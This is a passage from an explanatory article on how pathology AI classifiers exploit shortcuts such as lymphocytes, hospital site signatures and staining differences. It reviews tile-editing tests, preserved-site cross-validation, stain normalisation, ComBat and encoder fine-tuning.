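In another experiment, the researchers copied each high-risk melanoma's own lymphocyte-rich tiles to imitate a treatment that multiplies a patient's lymphocytes outside the body and returns them. Predicted risk fell by 2% with twice as many of these tiles and by 21% with 100 times as many. The pooling formula makes some trend resembling a dose response likely. If the lymphocyte-rich tiles start with 1% of the attention, 100 copies of each will have about half, and the slide's average vector moves steadily towards theirs as copies are added. The researchers state that the experiment does not test whether the treatment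 works.

### Searching for the decisive tiles

When nobody knows which tissue matters, HIPPO can search for it. The software removes each tile in turn, records the change in output and puts the tile back. It then deletes the tile with the largest effect in the chosen direction and repeats the process on the remaining tiles. Removing a fifth of the tiles from a 10,000-tile slide this way takes about 18 million runs of the pooling step, so the software can remove tiles in batches to save time.

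The example closest to a biomarker test for treatment is a model that predicts *IDH* mutations in brain tumours. On 38 slides where the model had missed a mutation, deleting the 20% of tiles found by the search corrected 76% of the errors, while deleting the 20% with the most attention corrected 16%. The two sets usually overlapped by about 70%, so a fairly small difference in which tiles were deleted had a large effect.

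The comparison favours the search because the search selects tiles for their effect on the output. The search also can't be used to fix errors in practice, since finding the misleading tiles required knowing that the tumour had a mutation. But it shows that, in most of the missed tumours, evidence for the mutation was present and other tiles outweighed it. A pathologist can examine those tiles to see what they have in common.

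In the survival models, attention was an even less reliable guide because it does not indicate whether a tile raises or lowers the predicted risk. Among high-risk slides, the 1% of tiles with the most attention lowered the predicted risk in 40% of breast cancers and 45% of melanomas.

### A recurrence score measured on tumour tissue

Kaczmarzyk, Van Alsten and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpretable prediction of recurrence risk in breast cancer*, applied the same tests to a molecular label, ROR-P, which is a score computed from gene activity that estimates how likely a breast cancer is to return. For tumours with oestrogen receptors and without HER2, doctors use such scores to help decide who needs chemotherapy.

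The researchers compared 14 encoders, 12 trained on pathology slides and 2 on everyday images. They trained attention-pooling models on 1,339 women from the Carolina Breast Cancer Study, which deliberately recruited many younger and Black women. They evaluated the models only on patients for whom the score is intended, 847 from Carolina (each scored by a model trained without her slides) and 613 from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public American collection.

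CONCH was the best encoder at separating high scores from the rest, with an AUROC of 0.81 in Carolina and 0.85 in TCGA. Predicting the exact score worked less well outside Carolina. H-optimus-0 had the highest correlation with the true score in Carolina, 0.64, but in TCGA it did worse than ResNet50, an encoder trained on everyday images.

In the Carolina cohort, none of the models differed significantly from the gene score in predicting actual recurrence within ten years, but with only 107 recurrences, a moderate difference could have gone undetected. In TCGA, which had 47 recurrences, neither the models nor the gene score significantly separated patients by recurrence risk.

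In slides with high predicted scores, the brightest tiles in the attention maps often contained irregular nuclei, disordered growth and borders between tumour and stroma. In the other slides, the brightest tiles were often stroma. Some maps were diffuse and did not indicate which tissue determined the prediction.

Kaczmarzyk and colleagues expected tumour tissue to be both necessary and sufficient for a high predicted score, because of how the score works. Its developers had used repeated samples of tumour tissue to choose genes that characterise the tumour itself. The Carolina laboratory also measured gene activity in cores one millimetre wide from tumour-rich areas.

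This prediction would have failed if the models had relied on distant stroma that happens to accompany high scores. Deleting the tumour would then have left the models' outputs high, and keeping only the tumour would have lowered them. Most heatmap inspections do not test a prediction that could fail in this way. The expected result would be different for a label that counts immune cells, such as some PD-L1 scores.

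### What happened without the tumour, and with nothing else

The researchers used only slides for which a model had predicted a high score with a probability above 0.5. Deleting the tumour lowered this probability significantly in every model. Cohen's d, which expresses the average change in standard deviations, ranged from −1.77 to −0.12. If the standard deviation were 0.2, the drops would be about 0.35 and 0.02. Tumour was "necessary" in every model only in the sense that deleting it lowered the average probability. In the model with the smallest effect, most of the predicted risk must have remained without the tumour.

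When the researchers kept only the tumour, the models using CTransPath, DiRLv2, H-optimus-0, Kaiko-L/14, Prov-GigaPath, UNI and Virchow2 showed no statistically significant change. Six of the other seven, all but Hibou-L, gave higher probabilities, so other tissue had been lowering the predicted risk in those six models. The increases were largest for the two encoders trained on everyday images rather than pathology slides, with d around 0.7, compared with less than 0.23 for most of the pathology encoders.

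A change that is not significant could still be real, and a confidence interval for each change would show how large it might be. Still, the results of deleting the tumour and deleting the other tissue support each other. Slides chosen for their high scores might score lower after any large edit, because the edit disturbs whatever made their scores high. Deleting the other tissue was also a large edit and generally did not lower the scores, so the drop after deleting the tumour is hard to explain as a side effect of editing.

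For the transplant, the researchers took five high-scoring and five low-scoring slides. Using a model based on H-optimus-0, the software tried each tile from the high-scoring slides in the low-scoring ones, kept the one that raised the prediction most, and repeated the process. This produced a set of 120 tiles, about 2 square millimetres of tissue. The tiles contained irregular nuclei, dividing cells, necrosis and invasive growth, and lacked tumour-infiltrating lymphocytes. They raised the predicted score every time they were added to other low- and medium-risk slides, including in models built on the other encoders.

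The encoders agree, which suggests that the tiles contain a feature that is not specific to one network. The selected tiles may lack lymphocytes because the models treat their absence as a sign of risk, or because the search favoured tiles packed with tumour cells, which leave little room for anything else. Inserting similar tumour tiles that contain lymphocytes would help separate these explanations, and inserting 120 random tumour tiles from the same donors would show how unusual the selected tiles are.

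### What the pen line encloses

Software made the tumour masks in the recurrence study by converting pen marks on the glass slides into outlines. A line around a tumour also encloses the stroma between the tumour glands, the vessels and any lymphocytes that have moved in, so the "tumour only" regions included these too.

A model that only measured lymphocytes or stroma inside the marked area could have passed both tests, because its prediction would change when that area was removed and stay roughly the same when everything else was removed. The study is good evidence that the pathology models' high-risk predictions do not depend on tissue far from the tumour, but it cannot show that the models use the tumour cells.

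Finer outlines would help only down to the size of a tile, which was 128 micrometres in both studies. To remove a lymphocyte and keep the cancer cell it touches, software has to change the image itself. *SCALE* (2026) argues that methods that add or remove tiles cannot show what altered tissue would look like, and proposes generating such changes across a whole slide. However, the classifier may respond to a flaw in the generated image. Innani and colleagues list artificial textures and impossible nuclear shapes among the risks, and recommend expert review. In *CPathOGen*, Rai (2026) checks that the generated images look realistic and contain the requested change before using them to test models of breast cancer subtype and survival.

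### Slides unlike any real one

Moving real tiles avoids painted artefacts, but the resulting slide may still be one that no patient could have. The metastasis models had trained on many lymph nodes without cancer, so a node with its tumour deleted was fairly similar to their training data. The recurrence models had trained only on slides from women with breast cancer, so a slide without any tumour is unlike their training data, and there is no correct score for it. Their output may reflect how they handle unusual input as much as how they use tumour.

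Transplanted tiles also carry their hospital's site signature, which could raise the predicted risk if high-risk donors came mostly from one hospital. Transplanting the same kind of tissue from low-risk donors at that hospital would control for this. HIPPO suits only models that ignore tile positions, because deleting tiles would leave gaps in the input to a model that uses those positions.

Even a perfect edit to a slide can only show how the model makes its predictions, not how the disease works. If deleting lymphocytes lowers an MSI prediction, the model uses lymphocytes, but the test cannot show why these cells accompany MSI.

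### Training with a second attention branch

Instead of editing slides after training, Chraki, Marza and colleagues (2026), in *CAR-MIL*, build a similar "what if" question into the training itself. Their model has two attention branches that share the same tile vectors and output layer. The main branch learns to predict the label. The second learns to change the prediction while altering the attention as little as possible. Both learn at the same time by minimising

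L = L_class + αL_diff + λL_near,

where α and λ set the importance of the last two terms. L_class is the usual penalty for a wrong prediction by the main branch. L_near measures the distance between the branches. In one version, it is the average difference between their raw attention values, before these become weights that sum to one. L_diff is small when the main branch favours the correct label more strongly than the second branch does. With two possible labels, it is

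L_diff = ln(1 + e^(−g)),

where g is the main branch's lead for the correct label minus the second branch's lead. Suppose a tumour has MSI. The main branch gives MSI a score of 1.0 and its absence 0, while the second branch gives 0.2 and 0.5. The leads are 1.0 and −0.3, so g is 1.3 and the penalty is 0.24. If both branches were identical, g would be 0 and the penalty 0.69.

Tiles that receive much more attention in the main branch than in the second should support the prediction, and tiles that receive much less should count against it. Ordinary attention does not make this distinction. On sets of handwritten digits, where the researchers knew which digits supported the label, the two branches identified evidence for and against it much better than ordinary attention did. On breast cancer slides, the model's confidence fell smoothly as the researchers removed the most important tiles, but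 not with ordinary attention.

Accuracy changed less. For *TP53* mutations in lung cancer, the average AUROC rose from 0.74 to 0.78 in the better version, but scores varied by about 0.04 between the five test splits, so the gain is uncertain.

CAR-MIL makes attention a better guide to what the model uses, but nothing in L distinguishes a shortcut from a real sign. If lymphocytes predict MSI in the training slides, the model may reduce L_diff most easily by giving them more weight in the main branch and less in the second. To discourage a particular shortcut, a developer would have to supply information that the labels don't contain. Kaczmarzyk, Saltz and Koo suggest training on edited slides. For example, a developer could add lymphocyte tiles to slides at random and leave the labels unchanged, to make lymphocytes less predictive. As with balancing the training data, this would suit a *BRAF*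 model better than an MSI model.

### Training on tumour tiles only

A simpler and common precaution is to exclude non-tumour tissue before training. Some developers use areas or small cores chosen by a pathologist instead of tumour-detecting software, as Couture describes. *Construction and exploratory validation of a digital pathology prognostic model* (2026) sorts colorectal tiles into nine tissue classes and keeps only those classed as tumour epithelium. Arslan and colleagues, by contrast, trained their biomarker models on all the tissue in each slide.

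Restricting the input prevents a model from using distant fat, muscle or normal glands. It can also make a small tumour easier to detect, as the lymph node experiments showed. In colon cancer, *Deep learning-based morphological feature analysis and the prognostic association study* reports that a survival model was more statistically significant and easier to interpret with tumour segmentation than without. The improvement in interpretability is partly built in, since features measured only in tumour will naturally look more relevant to it.

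How much performance a classifier loses when it is restricted to tumour tissue depends on where the label comes from. The loss should be small for ROR-P, which laboratories measure in tumour-rich tissue, and the tumour-only test suggests that most of the pathology models would lose little. The loss should be larger for PD-L1 scores that include immune cells, and for MSI, since MSIntuit did better on whole slides than on tumour alone.

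The tissue classifier can introduce a bias of its own. The nine-class model classified 94.4% of its validation tiles correctly, but its errors may not be evenly distributed. It gives each tile a single class, so it may not label a tile as tumour when the cancer cells are hidden among lymphocytes. Such tiles are especially common in tumours with MSI, and losing them would remove some of the best evidence of MSI.

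Developers can measure the trade-off by training one model on whole slides and another on only tumour tiles, then comparing their sensitivity separately in lymphocyte-rich and lymphocyte-poor tumours. If the whole-slide model has the higher AUROC but misses more of the lymphocyte-poor tumours with MSI, the added tissue has improved average performance but made it worse for those patients.

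## Why shortcuts fail at new hospitals and under other staining protocols

Even with distant tissue excluded, a classifier may fail at another hospital, where tumour cells, stroma and lymphocytes may look different or occur in different proportions. Shahamatdar and colleagues retested an older model that predicts lung cancer mutations. Its AUROC was 0.594 on slides from TCGA and 0.415 on slides from the Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida.

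The model had little accuracy to lose, since an AUROC of 0.594 is only slightly better than guessing. The 0.415 at Moffitt could mean that the model's cue pointed the wrong way there, but it could also be due to chance. With equal numbers of positive and negative tumours, 0.415 would be clearly worse than guessing only if there were about 90 or more of each. The two figures also don't show why the AUROC fell, and there are at least three possible reasons.

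| Failure | What goes wrong at the new hospital | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Misread cue | The stain or scanner changes how lymphocytes or stroma look, so the model no longer recognises them properly | Stain or scan the same tissue in two ways and compare the scores |
| Changed meaning | The model recognises the cue, but the cue is a better or worse sign of the biomarker in these patients | Measure the cue independently in patients with and without the biomarker at each hospital |
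| Learned site signature | The model used traces of the training hospitals as evidence, and these are now absent or misleading | Never train and test on patients from the same hospital, or vary the link between hospital and label on purpose |

### A cue that looks different

A laboratory that leaves slides in haematoxylin for longer gets darker nuclei. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) lists tissue processing, staining reagents and scanners as sources of variation that deep networks are sensitive to.

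Suppose an MSI classifier relies on lymphocytes as a cue and counts any nucleus with a darkness above 58 out of 100 as a lymphocyte. Lymphocyte nuclei average 70 and tumour nuclei 45. If another laboratory's stain is a quarter weaker, these values fall to about 53 and 34, and the classifier misses the lymphocytes. If the stain is a third stronger, they rise to about 93 and 60, and it starts counting tumour nuclei as lymphocytes. Weak staining would therefore make the classifier miss MSI, and strong staining would produce false positives. Real networks also use the size and shape of nuclei, so they should fail less abruptly.

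The encoder can pass such differences on to the classifier. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) examined how the encoder Phikon-v2 represents lymph node tiles from five Dutch hospitals. They clustered the feature vectors and measured how well the clusters matched the hospitals and the presence of cancer, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and about 0 is chance. The score was 0.46 for hospital and 0.00 for cancer. Tiles from the three hospitals that used the same scanner model formed a single cloud, while the other two hospitals each had a separate cloud.

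Researchers can find misread cues by scanning the same slides on two machines, or by washing out the dyes and restaining the sections. They should allow for the usual variation between repeat scans and compare the scores as well as the AUROCs. If every score falls by 0.1, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but patients just above the threshold are reclassified as negative.

A classifier's scores may change on a new scanner because it misreads lymphocytes in the new images, or because it has learned a site signature and responds to the scanner itself. Slides with hardly any lymphocytes can help to separate these explanations. Their scores should change little if the model is misreading lymphocytes, but they should change too if it is responding to the scanner.

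### A cue that means something else

Rescanning does not reveal the problem if the model recognises the cue correctly at both hospitals. The hypothetical lymphocyte-only classifier identified lymphocytes perfectly at both hospitals, but its AUROC was 0.775 at one and 0.675 at the other, where more of the tumours without MSI were inflamed. The University of Warwick quotes the lead author on its study of linked biomarkers as warning that such shortcuts often "fall apart" when conditions change.

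If a pathologist grades the lymphocytes at both hospitals, a developer can estimate how much of the drop comes from the change in case mix. In the example, 15% of the tumours without MSI were lymphocyte-rich at the first hospital and 35% at the second. The developer can reweight the first hospital's patients to match the second's, counting each lymphocyte-rich tumour without MSI 35/15 = 2.3 times and each lymphocyte-poor one 65/85 = 0.76 times. The reweighted AUROC is 0.675, so the change in case mix accounts for the entire drop. If the classifier had scored 0.60 at the second hospital, something else would have contributed, such as a misread stain.

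This calculation requires MSI results for some of the new hospital's patients. Like subgroup tests, it covers only the traits that somebody has graded.

### Site signatures in TCGA

More than 140 institutions supplied TCGA's slides, so it is an obvious place to look for site signatures. *Biased data, biased AI* tested how well feature vectors from 8,579 of these slides reveal the institution. A network pretrained on non-medical images identified it with 70% accuracy. A network of the same design, trained to recognise cancer types in TCGA, reached more than 86%. Hospitals supplied different cancer types, so part of this accuracy could come from recognising the cancer.

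Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) had already avoided that problem in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* by analysing six cancers separately, with more than 3,000 patients in total. Networks trained to identify the hospital had average AUROCs from 0.964 for squamous lung cancer to 0.998 for clear cell kidney cancer. Predicting the hospital from clinical information such as age, ancestry and stage gave an average AUROC of only 0.623, so differences in these recorded traits explain little of the signature. All the tiles came from tumour areas that a pathologist had outlined, so excluding other tissue does not remove the signature.

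The proportions of breast cancer patients who were positive for oestrogen receptors, progesterone receptors and HER2, and of those with *TP53* mutations, also differed significantly between hospitals. A classifier could therefore improve its predictions by recognising which hospital a slide came from.

Howard and colleagues tested how small a technical difference could be and still let a network tell slides apart. They trained networks to pick out 23 of 69 breast cancer slides from a single hospital. When they increased the hue, saturation and brightness of those 23 slides by up to 5%, the AUROC was 1.00. Choosing oestrogen receptor-negative slides for that group as well could not raise the AUROC, because the colour shift alone already separated the two groups perfectly.

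### Keeping each hospital in one fold

Developers often estimate accuracy by cross-validation. They divide patients into groups called folds, train on all but one, test on the one left out, and repeat until every fold has been the test set. In ordinary cross-validation, patients from one hospital are spread across several folds, so the model can learn the hospital's signature from some patients and use it on others.

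In an invented collection, six hospitals contribute 90 positive and 180 negative tumours.

| Hospital | Positive tumours | Negative tumours | Fold if each hospital stays together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 10 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 50 | 1 |
| C | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| D | 10 | 40 | 2 |
| E | 15 | 30 | 3 |
| F | 15 | 30 | 3 |

Suppose a model recognises only which hospital a patient came from and uses that hospital's share of positive tumours as the patient's score, 0.71 for hospital A and 0.09 for hospital B. In ordinary cross-validation, this model would have an AUROC of about 0.74 without using any biology. If each hospital's patients are all kept in one fold, the test hospitals are absent from the training data. Recognising the training hospitals then doesn't directly help, and the AUROC should be close to 0.5.

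Howard and colleagues call this preserved-site cross-validation. Assigning hospitals to folds at random could put most of the positive patients in one fold, so they use an optimisation program to balance them. If fold c contains N_cf patients with label f, there are N_f such patients altogether, and there are k folds, the program minimises

Σ (N_cf − N_f/k)²

over all folds and labels, with every hospital assigned to exactly one fold. In the invented collection, each fold has 30 positive and 60 negative tumours, so the sum is zero. In TCGA, the program matched the balance of ordinary cross-validation perfectly for 32 of 58 features.

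Average AUROC across the 58 features was 0.069 lower when the researchers kept each hospital's data in a single cross-validation fold. Of the 56 features that the networks could predict in ordinary cross-validation, 51 had a lower AUROC and 20 were no longer significantly predictable.

| Feature | Patients | Ordinary cross-validation | Each hospital in one fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RNF43* mutation, colorectal cancer | 556 | 0.688 | 0.494 |
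| *RHOA* mutation, head and neck cancer | 443 | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| *ALK* fusion, squamous lung cancer | 270 | 0.678 | 0.404 |
| Genetic ancestry, breast cancer | 905 | 0.798 | 0.507 |

The shortcut can also affect patients whose ancestry differs from that of most patients at their hospital. The University of Chicago was the only hospital in the collection whose breast cancer patients were mostly of African ancestry. The networks from ordinary cross-validation more often wrongly assigned African ancestry to tiles from its patients of European ancestry, which is consistent with their having linked the hospital's signature to ancestry. Only three of the 20 Chicago patients tested were of European ancestry, so this example illustrates the problem but is too small to measure it reliably.

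Receptor status and *TP53* mutations in breast cancer, and MSI and *BRAF* mutations in colorectal cancer, remained predictable with little or no loss. The MSI result is less secure than the others because most patients with a known MSI status came from a single organisation, and one fold contained more than three quarters of them.

A drop in preserved-site cross-validation does not prove that a model used a site signature. Hospitals in different folds also differ in case mix and staining, so the AUROC could also fall because a cue is misread or its meaning changes. Howard and colleagues add that the method can remove a true biological association if it occurs at only one hospital, and that results for rare mutations vary a lot by chance. *RNF43* shows why the method should not be treated as conclusive, since the newer model of Gustav and colleagues later reached an AUROC of 0.86 for this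 gene in new patients, helped by the gene's link with MSI.

### Hospital signatures in foundation models

Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, found that all nine foundation-model encoders they tested still captured differences between hospitals, despite having learned from many hospitals' slides. A linear classifier trained on the feature vectors identified almost perfectly which of two Dutch hospitals a lymph node tile came from. For squamous lung cancers from five sources, such a classifier identified the source with over 90% accuracy for most of the encoders, compared with 20% for guessing.

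The researchers then tested whether this information misleads a cancer classifier. They trained classifiers on 30,000 tiles, half of them cancer, and varied the share of cancer tiles that came from the first hospital: 50%, 67%, 83% or 100%. The normal tiles had the opposite distribution. In the test set, all the cancer tiles came from the second hospital and all the normal tiles from the first.

Accuracy was above 90% with balanced training data, but it fell below 50%, and to around 20% for some encoders, when hospital and label were completely correlated in training. The test reversed that correlation, so a model that used only the hospital would get every tile wrong. The classifiers therefore still used some real signs of cancer. The results are weak evidence of how often such failures occur in practice, because the training data were extreme and the 10,000 test tiles came from only four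 slides. Kömen and colleagues also acknowledge that the two hospitals' slides are known to look very different.

The newer encoders generally contained more hospital information than the older ones, yet classifiers that used them coped better with moderate imbalance. Reliance on hospital information therefore depends on how easily the classifier can use that information compared with the real signs of the disease, rather than on the amount in the encoder.

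*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) introduced a robustness index based on which images lie close together in feature space. The index is higher when neighbours share a tissue type and lower when they share only a hospital. Among ten encoders, mistakes about cancer type were attributable to images of other cancer types from the same hospital.

*Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (*Nature Communications*, June 2026) is a larger study by many of the same researchers. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute that led the work, it covered 20 encoders and about 100,000 tiles from 34 medical centres. The encoders' features predicted the hospital with 88–98% accuracy. In one case, a classifier labelled a clearly malignant tile as normal with high confidence because the tile came from a hospital that the classifier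 associated with healthy tissue. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises an earlier version of the study and gives robustness scores from 0.463 to 0.877, where 1 is full robustness. Encoders trained on more data tended to score higher. The Berlin company Aignostics took part in the research and uses the benchmark to promote its own encoder, so it has a commercial interest in the measure.

Robustness seems to be a fairly stable property of an encoder. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) applied a different measure to 20 encoders and ranked them similarly on three datasets, with a rank correlation of about 0.90.

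### Raising the correlation step by step

Developers usually combine tiles into one prediction per slide, which might weaken the hospital's influence or strengthen it. Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, tested six encoders on whole slides from four datasets, each with two classes and two hospitals. They increased the correlation between hospital and class in the training set while keeping the number of slides fixed. The test set never had this correlation, so a model that used only the hospital would score 50%.

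They measured the correlation with Cramér's V:

V = √[χ² / (M × min(|Y| − 1, |H| − 1))], where χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E.

M is the number of training slides, and |Y| and |H| are the numbers of classes and hospitals. O is the observed number of slides for each combination of class and hospital, and E is the number expected if class and hospital were unrelated. With two classes and two hospitals, the minimum of |Y| − 1 and |H| − 1 is 1, so V = √(χ²/M).

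Suppose a training set has 200 slides, with 100 from each class and 100 from each hospital. If each combination of class and hospital has 50 slides, V is 0. If one hospital supplies 75 positive and 25 negative slides and the other supplies 25 positive and 75 negative, each count differs from the expected 50 by 25. Then χ² = 4 × 25²/50 = 50, and V = √(50/200) = 0.5. If all the positive slides come from one hospital and all the negative ones from the other, V is 1.

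Carretero and colleagues trained models at V = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and reported the area under the curve of balanced accuracy against V, which they call AUCC. Because V runs from 0 to 1, AUCC is roughly the average balanced accuracy, in per cent, across the five levels. The table gives the average AUCC over the four datasets.

| Encoder | Attention pooling | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| CONCH | 85.0 | 81.4 |
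| KEEP | 76.5 | 78.8 |
| Virchow2 | 72.2 | 70.5 |
| UNI-2 | 71.9 | 70.3 |
| H-Optimus-1 | 67.7 | 67.0 |
| Kaiko | 67.3 | 65.3 |

Accuracy generally fell as the correlation rose. CONCH and KEEP, which learned from both images and text, had the highest averages. Scores on individual datasets ranged from 90.5 for CONCH on breast cancer subtypes to 54.7 for H-Optimus-1 on lymph node metastases, both with a transformer.

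The AUCC mixes accuracy with robustness. A model whose accuracy falls steadily from 90% to 50% as the correlation increases has an AUCC of 70, as does a model that scores 70% at every level of correlation, even though the first depends heavily on the hospital and the second doesn't depend on it at all. With a score of 54.7, a model must either have been poor from the start or dropped sharply as soon as there was any correlation.

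The training sets were also small. The breast cancer dataset contained only 39 lobular tumours, with at most 21 from any one hospital, so at V = 1 the model had very few examples of this class. Some of the loss at high correlation could come from too little variety in the training data, though the comparison between encoders is fair because the same restriction applied to all of them.

All four tasks were diagnosis or subtyping: benign or malignant skin tumours, lymph nodes with or without metastases, ductal or lobular breast cancer, and two types of lung cancer. The study therefore does not measure how much biomarker classifiers rely on the hospital signature. They may rely on it more than these classifiers do, because a mutation usually has fainter visible signs than a metastasis. The drops that Howard and colleagues found for several mutations are compatible with this, but nobody has tested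 it with the same encoders and steps in V.

### Correcting the colours

Stain normalisation changes a slide's colours to match a reference slide. Reinhard's method adjusts the average and spread of each colour channel:

x′ = (x − μ) × σ_ref/σ + μ_ref,

where μ and σ are the slide's own average and standard deviation, and μ_ref and σ_ref are those of the reference. Macenko's method estimates the colour of each dye and how much of it each pixel contains, then redraws the image with the reference colours.

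Stain normalisation that matches colour averages can distort a context cue. Suppose two slides have identical staining, with a blueness of 80 in lymphocyte areas and 20 in stroma. The reference slide is 10% lymphocytes, so its average blueness is 26 and its standard deviation is 18. The other slide is 50% lymphocytes, so its average is 50 and its standard deviation is 30. Reinhard's method would match both values to the reference slide's, reducing the blueness of the second slide's lymphocytes from 80 to 44, because it corrects for real inflammation as if it were excess dye.

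Normalisation also leaves much of the site signature in place. Kömen and colleagues found that classifiers using normalised tiles still identified the hospital with over 97% accuracy in the two-hospital dataset and over 80% in the five-source dataset for most encoders. Howard and colleagues found that colour normalisation hardly affected measures of texture, which also differed between hospitals. Converting the slides to greyscale did not hide their source either.

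Colour augmentation randomly alters the colours of the training tiles and leaves the test slides unchanged. Howard and colleagues' stronger version multiplied hue and saturation by random factors between 0.7 and 1.3. A network trained on lymphocytes in many shades should rely less on any particular shade. But 89% of the predictable features still had a lower AUROC when the researchers kept each hospital's slides together, because augmentation had not removed the other differences between hospitals. Howard and colleagues still recommend both techniques because other studies found that they improve accuracy at new hospitals.

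### Correcting the features

Feature harmonisation works on the encoder's output. ComBat, a method developed for measurements of gene activity, estimates how each hospital shifts and stretches every entry of the feature vectors, then reverses the change. In simplified form, for an entry h with an overall average of zero,

h′ = (h − γ) / δ,

where γ is the hospital's shift and δ its stretch. The full method also tries to preserve variation that comes from known biological traits.

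ComBat cannot separate the effect of a hospital from that of a disease if the two always occur together. Suppose an entry averages 2 in positive slides, all from hospital A, and 0 in negative slides, all from hospital B. The difference could come from the disease, the hospital or both, and there is no way to tell from the data how much each contributes. Subtracting all of it might remove the signal the classifier needs. *Sources of Batch Effects in Histopathology* describes separating technical from biological variation as a continuing challenge and notes that methods such as ComBat suit tables of measurements, which limits their direct use on images.

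In Carretero and colleagues' study, ComBat lowered the AUCC in 34 of 48 combinations of encoder, pooling method and dataset, and the average change over all 48 was a drop of 0.63 points. ComBat improved 9 of 12 results for lymph node metastases, in one case by 7.8 points, but lowered 11 of 12 for breast cancer subtypes, in one case by 8.5. BIFOLD is more favourable about corrections made after pretraining, saying that they can substantially reduce errors due to the hospital but not eliminate them. The studies used different tasks and measures, so a developer should test a correction on the intended task before relying on it.

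A third approach changes the encoder. Filiot and colleagues at the company Waiv fine-tuned ten encoders to ignore differences in staining and scanning. The average robustness index rose from 0.72 to 0.87, and average scores on slide-level tasks, which included predicting mutations, rose from 54.9 to 56.6. After fine-tuning, Phikon-v2's clusters of lymph node tiles matched the presence of cancer instead of the hospital, although none of the five hospitals had contributed to the fine-tuning. The improvement was uneven, and the older encoder Phikon still had a robustness index of only 0.24 on the same lymph node data. In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) trained a small addition to an encoder using strong augmentation and found fewer signs of dataset-specific information. These results are promising for misread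 cues and site signatures, but Waiv evaluated its own method, and independent tests on biomarkers would be more convincing.

### Why correction cannot restore a cue's meaning

None of these techniques would help the lymphocyte-only classifier at the hospital with more inflamed tumours. Even if the stain matched the training slides perfectly and every lymphocyte looked as expected, the classifier would still make about 298 false positive calls instead of 128, because it would be detecting real lymphocytes in tumours that do not have MSI.

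About 23% of all tumours are lymphocyte-rich at the first hospital and 40% at the second, so harmonisation with ComBat could lower the second hospital's lymphocyte values to align the hospitals' averages. But it would lower them for patients with and without MSI alike. Subtracting the same number from every value, or dividing every value by the same positive number, does not change their order, so the AUROC of a classifier that uses only this feature would remain 0.675. At a fixed threshold, the classifier might produce fewer false positives, but it would probably also miss more cases.

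Harmonisation could even remove useful information. If a hospital sees a higher proportion of patients with MSI, the tumours in its slides should have more lymphocytes on average. A correction that treats this difference as technical would make those patients look more like patients without MSI.

When the link between a cue and the biomarker changes at a new hospital, developers need molecular results from patients like those treated there. They can then choose a new threshold, or retrain the classifier with enough inflamed tumours without MSI that it has to use other features as well. Changing the threshold is easier, but it only reduces false positives by adding false negatives, or the reverse.

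### What success at a second hospital leaves open

Good results at another hospital don't prove that a classifier has learned real biology, though developers often treat them as proof. Testing at a second hospital can expose a shortcut only if the shortcut works less well there. If the proportions of MSI and non-MSI tumours that are lymphocyte-rich are the same as at the first hospital, the lymphocyte-only classifier will again have an AUROC of 0.775.

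*BRAF* mutations provide a real example. In the study by Niehues and colleagues, predictions from slides were about equally accurate in the British and German patients, but so were the predictions of the model that used only age, sex and tumour position. That model transferred because these facts are associated with *BRAF* mutations similarly in both countries. *BRAF* also remained predictable when Howard and colleagues kept each TCGA hospital in one fold, although subgroup tests have since shown that classifiers predict it partly from the appearance of MSI.

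Technical cues can also remain predictive at a second hospital. The three Dutch hospitals with the same scanner model were close together in Phikon-v2's feature space, so a classifier trained at one of them might do well at another but fail at a hospital with a different scanner. Howard and colleagues warn that a model can retain biases from staining patterns even after passing an external test, and they recommend further testing at individual hospitals if the biomarker's frequency varies widely between them.

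A second hospital is most useful if developers choose it because the suspected cue should behave differently there. For an MSI classifier that may rely on lymphocytes, they need a hospital with many inflamed tumours without MSI, or many tumours with MSI and few lymphocytes. To test for a site signature, they need one with a different scanner and staining protocol. A hospital chosen only because its slides were available may share the conditions that made the shortcut work.
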